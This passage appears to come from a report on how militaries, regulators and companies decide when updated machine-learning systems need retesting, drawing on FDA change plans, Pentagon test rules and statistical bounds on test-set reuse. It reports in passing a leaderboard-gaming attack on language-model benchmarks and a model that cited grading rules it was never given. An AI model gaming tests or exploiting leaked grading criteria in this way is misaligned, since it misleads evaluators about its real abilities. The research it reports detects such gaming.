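If a system has no planned end date, dividing a fixed error budget over an endless series of updates leaves almost nothing for each one, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoided it in their 2019 simulations by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 decisions, so each share of the budget became available again once its decision left the window. This guarantee covers only the window, so an army that renews a 5% budget every January could have up to a 40% chance of at least one false approval in ten years. For longer periods,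 Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this kind of error control assumes the distribution of data does not change. One case in the 2019 simulations had two versions whose ranking changed over time. The strict policy ended with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating, because it approved versions that looked good only at the time of testing. For the detector, a version that passes on summer images may be the wrong one for winter.

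### How a test set wears out

Test results stop being fair estimates of how a version performs on new images if the army keeps using the same test set and the developer learns from the results. Suppose the developer tries a change that makes no real difference on new images but happens to help with a few of the test images. The version passes, so the developer takes the change further. After several rounds, the detector fits the peculiarities of those 1,000 vehicles, even if the developer has never seen the test images.

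Feng and colleagues simulated this in their 2022 paper. They started with the best possible model, so that every change made it worse. A developer proposed 50 changes and learned only whether each one passed a test on the same 100 cases. Whenever a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction. With a 10% chance of error at each test and no correction for repetition, the procedure approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. By the end, it reported that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had in fact fallen by 0.025. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.)

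Testers can protect themselves by making the test set large enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that a success rate measured on n independent cases differs from the true rate by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). If M different versions might come up for testing, the chance that any of their results is that far off is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for n gives

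n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 2 points (ε = 0.02) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05):

| Situation | M | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 | about 4,600 |
| Twelve versions fixed in advance | 12 | about 7,700 |
| Twelve versions, each shaped by earlier passes and failures | 2¹² = 4,096 | about 15,000 |

M is so large in the last row because the developer could respond to January's result in two ways, to the first two results in four ways, and so on. Only twelve versions will exist, but nobody knows in advance which twelve, so the test set has to be large enough for every possible version. Even so, reusing one test set takes far fewer cases than collecting a new one every month, since twelve separate sets would need about 93,000 cases for the same overall confidence.

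These numbers are conservative because the inequality has to hold for any success rate. For a single version that finds about 93% of vehicles, the ordinary confidence interval formula gives about 625 cases. But the bound also assumes, optimistically, that the developer learns only pass or fail from each report. If each report were one of ten grades, M would be 10¹² and the test set would need about 39,000 cases. If testers send back pictures of the missed vehicles, the bound no longer applies. Engineers need such pictures, so testers should take them from a separate set of cases.

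### Testing every change automatically

Software teams often use continuous integration, which automatically tests each change to a program as soon as an engineer submits it. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a version of this, called ease.ml/ci, for learned models. The user writes a condition, such as "the new model must be at least 2 points more accurate than the old one", and states the tolerance, the confidence and the number of versions to test. The program calculates how many test cases the user must supply, tests each version, and raises an alarm when the test set has reached its limit. The user then supplies a new set and can give the old one to the developers.

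The user also chooses how much the developers learn. In one mode, results go to an email address that the developers can't access, so M is the number of versions, or 12 for twelve versions. In another, developers see every pass or failure, and M is 2¹². A hybrid mode reports every result but retires the test set after the first pass. While a set is in use, the developers have seen only failures on it, so there is only one possible history and M is again 12. The hybrid mode suits a team that tries many ideas and rarely succeeds, but an army that approves most of its monthly updates would need a new test set almost every month.

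Comparing two versions takes more data than measuring one. On a single case, the new version can do better than the old one, worse or the same, so the difference ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of one version's score. Doubling the range quadruples the sample needed, from 15,000 to about 60,000 in the army's case. Renggli and colleagues reduce the sample by relying on the fact that successive versions usually agree. For 32 versions, a tolerance of 1 point and 99.99% confidence, the basic method needs about 642,000 cases if developers see every result. Their method needs 67,000 if each new version changes at most 10% of the answers. As in Balachandran's method, only the cases on which the versions differ need labels, which means about 2,200 labels per update, or three hours of work at five seconds each.

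A trial of ease.ml/ci used eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. The basic formula required 44,268 test cases, and the organisers had published 5,509. Because the program's methods reduce the number of cases needed, those were enough to check for a 2-point improvement with a tolerance of 2 points. Under all three conditions tried, the program kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, which was consistent with the models' scores on the published test data. ease.ml/ci cannot detect a change in the conditions of use, so its guarantees hold only while the test cases still represent those conditions.

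### How much harm reuse does in practice

The sample sizes above protect against a worst-case developer, but ordinary developers seem to do much less damage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports the best-known check of this. Researchers had compared models on the same two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for years. The study built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. If reusing the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, they lost the least, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The study attributes the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

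This is more reassuring for an engineer choosing the better of two versions than for a buyer, because a model that scored 90% on the old images might score under 80% on new ones collected in nearly the same way.

Image benchmarks have held up well under repeated use, but Allouah and Duchi (2026) doubt that the same will be true of tests with many separate scores (*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*). A common explanation for the success of image benchmarks is that developers mostly react to clear improvements over the best model so far, so few results influence their work. When a test gives separate scores for five or ten tasks, many more models are the best at some task, so many more results can guide the next attempt.

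Researchers attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combining the most successful programs by majority vote. When the attacker could see an overall score only if it set a new record, the combined program came first on the reused questions but not on withheld ones in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the attacker could see each program's task scores unless an earlier program had matched or beaten it on every task. The attack never produced a program that came first on the withheld questions.

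The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Twelve honest updates a year would do far less harm. The army needs separate results for desert and forest, but it can still withhold them from the developer, who can manage with only a pass or fail.

A more direct problem for language models is that the test questions themselves get into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four publicly available models on 20 benchmarks. After answering one question, some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of them. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, that model's average over all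 the benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell by only 1.5 points.

The corrected score is a lower limit, because a model may well be able to solve a problem it has memorised without relying on memory. ERNIE's corrected HumanEval score of 4% certainly understates its programming ability, but its original score of 100% is no use as a measure of that ability either.

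Leaks can also distort a comparison between versions. The same study looked for cases of a model mentioning, during a task, grading rules that appeared nowhere in its instructions. Kimi K3 did this on one of 63 tasks and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on nine. In a separate check on 89 programming tasks, K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68% when the tasks were slightly modified. The modified tasks may be harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop. A buyer who sees a new version score higher on a public test should also check it on unpublished questions.

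### Withholding, replacing and enlarging the test data

The Department of Defense manual deals with leaks by separating four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance |
| Validation | Developers check learning and adjust the training settings | Comes from the same population as the training data |
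| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | Both sides have it, so that they evaluate the model consistently |
| Independent test | Testers evaluate operational performance | Developers never receive it, and it shares no case with the other three |

Programme managers, together with the test organisations, also have to appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test datasets and keep some of them in reserve. The agent matters when only the contractor has enough images, because somebody other than the model's developers then has to choose which ones to hold back.

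A developer can't train on images that are withheld, but can still learn about them from the test results. The manual doesn't limit how many versions testers may try on one independent set, or how much they may report back. A programme could set both limits in its test plan, for example by allowing twelve versions per set and reporting only pass or fail.

When a test set reaches its limit, the testers can replace it and give the old images to the developer, who can still use them for training or validation. The testers can't reverse this step, because the images are then no longer withheld.

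Replacing a test set also lets testers find out whether the developer had gradually fitted the detector to the old one. Suppose version L, the twelfth version, finds 95% of the vehicles in the old set and 91% in a new set of the same size. The new images might be harder. Testers can check this by running version A on both sets, because the developer built version A before seeing any results. If A drops from 93% to 92%, the new images account for about 1 point of L's drop, and the other 3 points suggest that the developer had fitted the detector to the old set. With only 1,000 vehicles in each set, that 3-point difference would still be uncertain.

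As a third remedy, the manual calls for the independent test dataset to grow and become more comprehensive over time, and for programmes to define that growth in their requirements and test plans. New images add conditions that the first set lacked, but they don't restore the independence of the old images. If the testers add 500 new vehicles to 1,000 that the developer has been learning from for a year, the developer has still learned from two thirds of the set.

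A growing test set also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Suppose the 500 new vehicles are all in snow. Version A scored 93% in January, and version L scores 91% on the enlarged set in December, so the detector seems to have got worse. Running A on the enlarged set shows the opposite:

| | Original 1,000 vehicles | 500 vehicles in snow | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 93% | 60% | 82% |
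| Version L | 94% | 85% | 91% |

*Who Improves the Robot?* gives two ways to keep comparisons valid after someone extends an evaluation set. Evaluators can test the earlier versions again on the new set, or they can compare all versions on an anchor subset that never changes. Testing again is the better choice for stored images, if the army has kept A's files and the software to run them. It is expensive if the test needs flights. If a new camera produces images that A can't process, testing A again is impossible, and the army also has to choose a later version to replace A as its fixed reference.

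An anchor subset avoids those drawbacks, but the army reuses it more than any other part of the test set. The evaluators can keep its results reliable by using it only to follow the trend, without reporting the results to the developer or basing approvals on them. The twelve versions then don't depend on the anchor, and 7,700 cases are enough to measure all of them to within 2 points. Once the army rejects a version because of its anchor score, the developer learns something about the anchor, and the army needs the larger sample size.

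## Deciding in advance which changes need new tests

The army's approval rule is the same for every update, but compressing the detector to run on a smaller computer raises different doubts from training it to recognise a new kind of vehicle. The army will spend most of its time testing if it repeats every test after every change, but without any retesting it has to take the developer's word that nothing got worse.

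Most organisations that face this problem try to sort changes before anyone makes them. A retest trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a programme must test a changed system again. A change plan is an approved document that says which updates a developer may make without new approval, and which tests each must pass. Sorting in advance matters because once an update is finished, the developer has paid for it and the users want it, so both have reasons to call it minor.

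### The FDA's change plans

American makers of medical devices must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that a maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a list of planned changes with the original application, and reviews the list together with the device.

The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. An earlier edition with the same title came out in December 2024. The August edition keeps the three-part plan and has six worked examples, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary by Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

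The plan starts by describing the changes. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can verify, so "we will retrain the model to improve it" would be too vague. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person installs the updates, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from more scanner models, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

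The next part is a protocol that explains how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release for each change. The developers are not allowed to see the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. This protects against bio-creep, in which small losses in performance add up over successive versions. The maker also has to check the properties it didn't mean to change.

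If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it. The 2024 text makes one exception, which lets a maker test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if someone loaded the wrong file, but a maker that looks hard enough for such causes gets extra attempts, and each one gives a bad version another chance to pass.

In the last part, the maker assesses the impact of the changes by weighing the benefits and risks of each one alone, explaining how one change affects another, and considering them all together. For the detector, compression might do no harm with the current camera but remove the fine detail that makes a new camera worth having.

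The FDA's invented examples show where it draws the line:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive-care patients | Retraining cuts false alarms, and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's | The retrained model can also predict a crisis before it starts, and the maker wants to say so |
| Skin-lesion analyser for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A thermal camera, or a version for patients |
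| Adviser on ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular disorder | Retraining for them, but with a different way of establishing the right answers |

The ventilator example is the most instructive. The change was on the list, but the maker couldn't follow the protocol. A pass mark means little if the maker establishes the right answers by a different method from the one the mark was set for.

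Although the guidance isn't binding, makers must follow an authorised plan. A device changed in breach of its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan usually requires a new application. Rival companies often win clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. They must compare theirs with the version that existed before any planned changes, which keeps a series of small losses from spreading from one company's product to the next.

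### One device updated under its plan

Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised its first version together with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the maker used the plan. The maker's staff wrote part of the paper.

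The update added a second model with a different architecture, which also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the old model works alone. The plan allowed the new version to be at most 10 percentage points worse than the old one, and the maker ran both on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
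| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (217 patients without it) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight of the old version's errors and made two new ones.

The margin is more questionable than the result. A loss of 10 points from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 found. The maker based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which was 31%. A smaller original study would have given a wider interval and so permitted a larger loss, but the margin should depend on how much harm patients can accept, whatever the size of the study.

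Reusing the 300 patients made the comparison cheap and precise. But it adds no evidence about how the system performs at other hospitals, and the test will become less useful each time the maker tries another version on the same patients.

### What is known about plans in practice

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. For 72% of those plans, public documents described all the elements the researchers looked for. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). The two studies evidently counted different sets of devices, so the difference between their figures is not evidence of a trend.

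The study that reported the lower figure describes it as a possible missed opportunity and suggests that unidentified barriers may explain it. But many makers may simply not plan to update their models. *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after release, notes that makers generally lock their models once authorised.

The FDA has sometimes been more flexible than its examples suggest. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes a speaker named Paulsen on "a handful" of authorised plans that change a device's indications, for instance by adding a human genetic variant.

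None of this shows whether plans are good for patients. Finding out would require comparing devices updated under a plan with devices whose makers applied to the FDA again or didn't update them. The FDA's records of adverse events would be of limited help because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual loss of performance isn't a reportable event. An update that lowers a device's sensitivity by 3 points could go unnoticed for years.

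### The European rule

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A provider needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that this requirement doesn't apply to changes the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition has to be. One provider might write that it will retrain on images from the same scanners and release only versions that score within 2 points of the original. Another might write that it will retrain periodically to maintain performance, which would allow almost any change. The FDA avoids this by asking makers to link each change to a test with a pass mark. Until European regulators ask for something similar, how well the exception protects users will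 depend on the quality of each assessment.

*Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* takes an approach similar to the FDA's. It recommends that developers of medical software set criteria in advance for when an update needs validating again, release updates in stages, and decide beforehand what would make them stop or go back to the old version.

### Triggers and access in the Pentagon's manual

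The Department of Defense manual requires each programme manager to write a maintenance strategy that sets the programme's own criteria for further operational testing after fielding. The programme's test strategy must also include a monitoring plan that identifies changes to the design or the environment that may call for more tests. An opponent's new camouflage can therefore trigger a retest even if the developer hasn't changed the software.

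Test plans must state when, how and how often models are trained, and which tests follow each round of training. They must also identify which aspects of performance are changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests. For the detector, the plan might describe training and testing this way: "The developer retrains monthly on all labelled images. Each version runs on the independent test set and must pass separately for desert and forest."

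The manual gives programmes more freedom than the FDA gives device makers. It has no list of suitable changes and no numerical limits, so a programme could satisfy its wording with a trigger such as "a significant change in performance". People would then have to argue about what counts as significant after the update, when that is hardest to settle.

A trigger is also useless if nobody tells the army about the change, which is one reason the manual calls for access to be written into contracts. Besides the training data, it says test organisations should seek access to the developer's computing environment, the models' architectures and trained parameters, and the training settings, in enough detail to check the developer's own results. They should also seek safety documentation, and software emulations that let testers try a new version without the real hardware.

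This access lets the army see that version C differs from version B only in its compression, and choose the tests accordingly. Otherwise, it has to treat every new file as a full retraining. Buyers of commercial language models will rarely get the training data, but they can at least ask for advance notice of changes and a version name that always refers to the same model.

### New models within 30 days

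However, the AI strategy that the secretary of war signed on 9 January 2026 favors faster deployment. In this memorandum, the Department of War (2026) orders its AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove obstacles, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

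The secretary argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not estimate either risk, but the case for speed is serious. Project Maven's models failed in Ukraine until developers retrained them on new images, and an army that had to wait a year for permission to use the retrained models would have been worse off. Deciding to keep an old version in service can also cause harm, and nobody tests for that harm.

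The argument for requiring evidence is that newer versions are sometimes worse for a particular job or for people who have learned the old version's weaknesses. The newer Qwen model was worse at law, and in Bansal and colleagues' game, the newer version was worse for people who were used to the old one's weaknesses.

A small calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass the detector each month, and the detector is updated monthly. Nine in ten updates find 20 more vehicles a month than the version already in service, and the tenth finds 100 fewer. Each version stays in service until the next one arrives, unless it is the bad one, which the tests always catch. The army then keeps the version it has. For simplicity, the gains don't accumulate.

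| Time spent testing each update | Extra vehicles found over ten months |
|---|---|
| No tests | 80 |
| One night | about 175 |
| Two weeks | about 95 |
| A month | 0 |

Testing is the better choice if it is quick, but not if it takes as long as the gap between versions. The numbers are invented, and they count a missed truck the same as a misread ambulance, which no army should do. Still, the time a test takes seems to matter more than whether officials favor testing. The manual says operational testing must keep pace with model development.

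In thirty days, testers can run a model on every stored image and have operators try it for a week, but they can complete 2,995 passes over ambulances only if the army can fly about 100 a day. To get both speed and evidence, a programme therefore needs a change plan, with test data, pass marks and crews ready before the new model appears.

The memorandum also proposes putting AI in operators' hands and collecting feedback "within days not years". Feedback works for failures that operators can see. They will notice immediately if a new version reports sheds as tanks, but they won't notice the tanks that both they and the detector missed. An army that relied on feedback alone might prefer a version with a higher confidence threshold because it raises fewer false alarms, even though it misses more vehicles.

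It is unclear how much the memorandum changes the testing rules. The board can't waive tests that Congress requires, but the triggers for new tests in the Department of Defense manual aren't set by statute. For programmes on the operational-test office's oversight list, the manual lets that office's director decide on exceptions, and the memorandum doesn't mention this power. Official listings still showed the manual as unamended in July 2026, six months after the memorandum.

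There may be few test requirements to waive for many of the models the 30-day rule covers, because commercial frontier models are mostly generative AI, which the manual excludes. The Pentagon will therefore make its fastest updates to systems for which it has no binding operational test procedure.

### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

Programmes that want a simple trigger for new tests are often drawn to the size of the change, with a full test for a big change and a quick check for a small one. Size would be a convenient trigger because engineers can count changed lines of code or new training images before running anything.

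A large change can have a small effect. When Fibresolve's maker added an entire second model with a new architecture and three new inputs, 10 answers in 300 changed. Small changes can matter more than their size suggests. Suppose an engineer changes one line of the software that reads the detector's camera, and it now delivers the colours in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. The model's weights and their hash stay the same, but sand now appears blue in the images it receives. Even changing only the random seed can matter, as it did for D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers, whose results varied widely on pixelated images.

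Developers of large general-purpose models have also used the size of a change to decide when to run new tests. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set the threshold at a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. All three companies have since revised their policies.

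These rules were meant to detect dangerous new abilities, and more training is a plausible warning sign of those. They would be a poor way to detect that a system has stopped doing something it used to do, because rewriting a model's instructions can change how the system behaves without using any training compute.

It is better to measure the size of the effect by counting how many answers on stored images differ between the versions. The limit that triggers new tests should apply to each condition separately. A new version that changes 40 of 1,000 answers stays under an overall limit of 5%, but if all 40 are among the 200 answers for vehicles in forests, a fifth of those answers have changed.

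Tests on stored images also can't show the effect of a change to a part of the system that the images bypass. If testers load their pictures from a disk instead of through the camera software, they will never see the swapped colours. So a plan needs to account for the kind of change as well as how many answers it alters.

### Four changes to the detector

The army's plan might sort four likely changes like this:

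| Change | Tests on stored images | New flights | New approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compression | Compare with the uncompressed model | A short check on the aircraft's computer | No |
| More desert images | All conditions, against version A and the latest version | A sample, plus ambulances | No, if it passes |
| New sensor | Little use | Both cameras on one aircraft | Only if the sensor is outside the plan's specification |
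| New vehicle class | Old classes again, plus a new labelled set | Yes, with crews | Yes |

Compression is the easiest case because the compressed model is supposed to give the same answers as a model the army has already tested. Testers can run both models on any number of unlabelled images from the region where the aircraft will fly. They can then use Balachandran's method to calculate an upper limit on the gap between the two error rates. That limit is too loose for the ambulance requirement, so they should also run the compressed model on every stored picture of an ambulance and look at each answer that changed. They need the flight to check speed, since a model that runs too slowly on the aircraft may skip video frames.

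Retraining with added desert images can make the system worse in conditions that nobody was trying to improve, as version B's losses in forest showed. The testers therefore need separate results for each condition, even though the system's purpose and inputs stay the same and a device maker could put this kind of retraining in an FDA plan.

The ambulance requirement requires the most testing. Even with credit for A's record, a new version may need about 1,550 clean passes of its own, which is too many for a monthly update. The army could retrain less often, or it could put ambulance recognition in a separate component that stays frozen while the rest of the detector changes. The component's old record would then count for more, but not in full, because a retrained detector would make different mistakes for it to catch.

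A new sensor makes most of the stored evidence irrelevant, because the old camera took the pictures. The cheapest good test is to carry both cameras on the same aircraft and compare the results vehicle by vehicle. If the two disagree about as often as versions A and B did, the army again needs about 1,400 vehicles for a 2-point margin. Whether the change also needs approval depends on the sensor. The FDA's example of the skin-lesion analyser is a good model for this decision. The plan could include another daylight camera of at least the same resolution, but an infrared one would need new training data and a new decision. The Air Force's experimental missile recogniser did badly with data from a different sensor, which is a reason to keep the plan's sensor specification tight.

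Adding a new vehicle class, such as mobile radars, changes what the army relies on the detector for. No earlier version recognised mobile radars, so there is nothing to compare the new one with, and somebody has to decide what percentage of them it must find. If the requirement is 90%, testing on roughly 200 independent examples would give a detector that really finds 95% a good chance of showing that it meets the requirement. The testers should also repeat the tests for the old classes, because some trucks that the detector used to identify correctly may now be reported as radars. Crews have to take part in the tests too, because a commander may act differently on a report of a radar than on a report of a truck.

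The table orders changes by how much of the old evidence still describes the changed system. This has little to do with how much work a change takes the developer. Adding a class might take an afternoon of extra training, while a good compression method can take months.

### Expiry dates for evidence

Triggers depend on someone noticing a change. An expiry date covers unnoticed changes by requiring the army to test again after a set time, even if nothing appears to have changed.

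Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, develop this idea for organisations in general. They define confidence as the degree to which the available evidence justifies a decision, such as keeping a system in service. The organisation sets a threshold for each decision in advance, higher for more dangerous systems, and acts only while its confidence is above the threshold. Without new evidence, confidence falls as users adapt, conditions change and developers retrain. They illustrate this with a formula:

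confidence at time t = starting confidence × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of decay. The evidence expires when confidence reaches the threshold, after

ln(starting confidence / threshold) / λ.

If the army starts at 95% and its threshold is 90%, the evidence lasts 5.4 months at a decay rate of 1% a month, but only about a month at 5%. How long it lasts depends almost entirely on the decay rate, λ, which Srivastava and Sah don't measure for any system.

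The paper calls the formula illustrative and the confidence score a conceptual construct, and it notes that real decay is often sudden. The formula also doesn't quite match the paper's description of decay. It takes confidence down to zero, whereas the description says confidence falls to the level it would have with no evidence. The paper says a stable classifier might keep its justification for years and an AI agent in a changing market for only weeks, which is a reasonable guess. The paper proposes a way of thinking about expiry, and its most practical advice is to base retest dates on measured decay instead of the calendar.

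For the detector, the army could try to follow that advice by testing version A on newly collected images at regular intervals. If opponents gradually improve their camouflage and A loses 0.3 points a month, it will fall from 93% to the required 90% in ten months. But with 1,000 vehicles in each test, the army would have an 80% chance of detecting the decline only after a drop of about 3.5 points, which takes nearly a year, and by then the detector would already be below the requirement.

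The first expiry date therefore has to be a cautious judgement. The army might start with six months for results on average performance, and lengthen or shorten the period as new results come in. Different evidence can have different expiry dates. Measurements of how fast the model runs on the aircraft's computer may stay valid until the model or the computer changes, while results against an opponent's camouflage could be out of date within weeks.

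The army still needs triggers when it sets an expiry date, because some of the evidence about version A stops applying on the day the developer releases version B. It should test again at the expiry date or at the first trigger, whichever comes sooner.

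## The fielding decision: weighing evidence, limiting use and monitoring

Version B has been through every test in the army's change plan, and somebody has to decide whether it replaces version A on the aircraft. The evidence comes from stored images, flights over ambulances, and a trial in which crews worked with version A. None of it shows directly how B will perform in service. Whether it is enough depends partly on how serious a mistake would be and how soon the army could notice and undo it.

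### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written one kind, called a safety case, to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and an argument explains why evidence, such as a test result, supports it. Writers split a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence.

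The main claim for version B might be that it is acceptable for finding vehicles in desert regions until September. It could break down like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft carry the version that the testers tested | Matching hashes, and matching records of the threshold and the operators' procedure | Any update |
| B finds at least 90% of vehicles in desert | 793 of 800 vehicles in stored images | Retraining, a new camera or new camouflage |
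| B rarely reports an ambulance as a military vehicle | 2,995 clean passes by A and 1,550 by B | Retraining |
| Operators accept most of B's correct reports | A trial with crews who used version A | The update from A to B, which has already happened |

The last row justifies the effort, because a buyer skimming test reports could easily read that operators accept 90% of correct reports in the desert and not notice that those reports came from A.

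Safety cases in older industries needed the last column less, since an argument usually stayed valid until the next design change. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company building on another firm's language model can't freeze the configuration that its safety case describes.

They propose four reusable patterns of argument, including one for systems that keep changing, which covers updates and redeployment. Each round of design or testing updates the case, which links its claims to current measurements and records which test result supports which safeguard against which risk. They also envisage a registry that preserves each validated version of a case, so an auditor could compare B's case with A's. So far, they have demonstrated the approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different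 from a sensor on a military aircraft.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends assurance cases but warns that they take a lot of time, can become hard to manage, and give no easy way to work out overall confidence. For example, if an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims in the table, the probability that all four are true could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Linking the separate studies adds further doubt.

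### The decision support key

Pentagon programmes also organise evidence by starting with the decisions it will inform. A Department of Defense instruction on operational testing, in force since December 2024, requires every programme's test strategy to include an Integrated Decision Support Key. For each decision, the key must specify what kind of data is needed and how much. Planners must also use results collected for earlier decisions as fully as possible, and allow for what they will be able to collect before later ones.

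In the detector's key, the decision to replace A with B might require 1,400 vehicles processed by both versions and 1,550 passes over ambulances. An engineer choosing between two candidate models might need only the stored images. If the army will decide about the desert in March and the forest in June, it can postpone most forest flights until after March.

The instruction also requires test organisations to have a formal process for deciding whether earlier data are good enough to count. This process must include a review of data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. The instruction gives no formula for how much affected data should count, so testers still have to choose a method, such as conservative Bayesian inference, and justify it.

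The key can list the data for a decision, but programme staff still have to judge whether one more test is worth its cost.

### What another test is worth

Suppose the assessor puts the probability that B is acceptable at 85%. Over its month in service, an acceptable version would gain the army 10 units of value compared with keeping A, and an unacceptable one would cost 40. Keeping A counts as 0. The expected value of fielding B now is

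0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5.

The army could instead run a further test, which costs 1 unit and passes 90% of acceptable versions and 20% of unacceptable ones. If it fields B only after a pass, the expected value is

0.85 × 0.90 × 10 − 0.15 × 0.20 × 40 − 1 = 5.45.

The test more than doubles the value of the decision. But the answer changes if an unacceptable version would do less harm:

| | An unacceptable version costs 40 | An unacceptable version costs 5 |
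|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 0 | 0 |
| Field B now | 2.5 | 7.75 |
| Test B, and field it only if it passes | 5.45 | 6.5 |

A test has value only if some result would change the decision. If B fails this one, the probability that it is acceptable drops from 85% to 41%. When the loss from a mistake is 40, fielding B makes sense only if that probability is at least 80%, so a failure would stop the release. When the loss is 5, a probability of 33% is enough. The army should then field B whether it passes or fails, so it has no reason to run the test.

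Nobody can measure these costs precisely, but rough estimates are enough for this decision. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is the best option whenever a mistake would cost between about 15 and 220 units. Below that range the army should field B at once, and above it the army should keep A, because even a pass would leave too much risk. Two officers who disagree about whether the cost is 30 or 60 can still agree to run the test. The same is true if they disagree about the 85%, provided both their estimates fall between about 53% and 94%.

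The calculation also shows that no test of B can be worth more than 6 units, because even a perfect and free test would raise the expected value only to 8.5. Delay reduces a test's value. If the test under consideration took up half of B's month in service, the expected value would drop to about 2.2, slightly less than that of fielding B immediately.

This way of deciding assumes that enough benefit can offset any harm. Under the testing policy, 3% of updates would be unacceptable versions that the tests failed to catch, but the average gain outweighs the harm they would do. That reasoning doesn't suit errors in which the system misidentifies an ambulance, and the army has a separate limit for those.

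### How Waymo approves a release

The robotaxi company Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes such decisions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), all from Waymo, lists twelve criteria for reviewing a release, meaning a particular combination of software and hardware for a particular use. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces a new type of vehicle.

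| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
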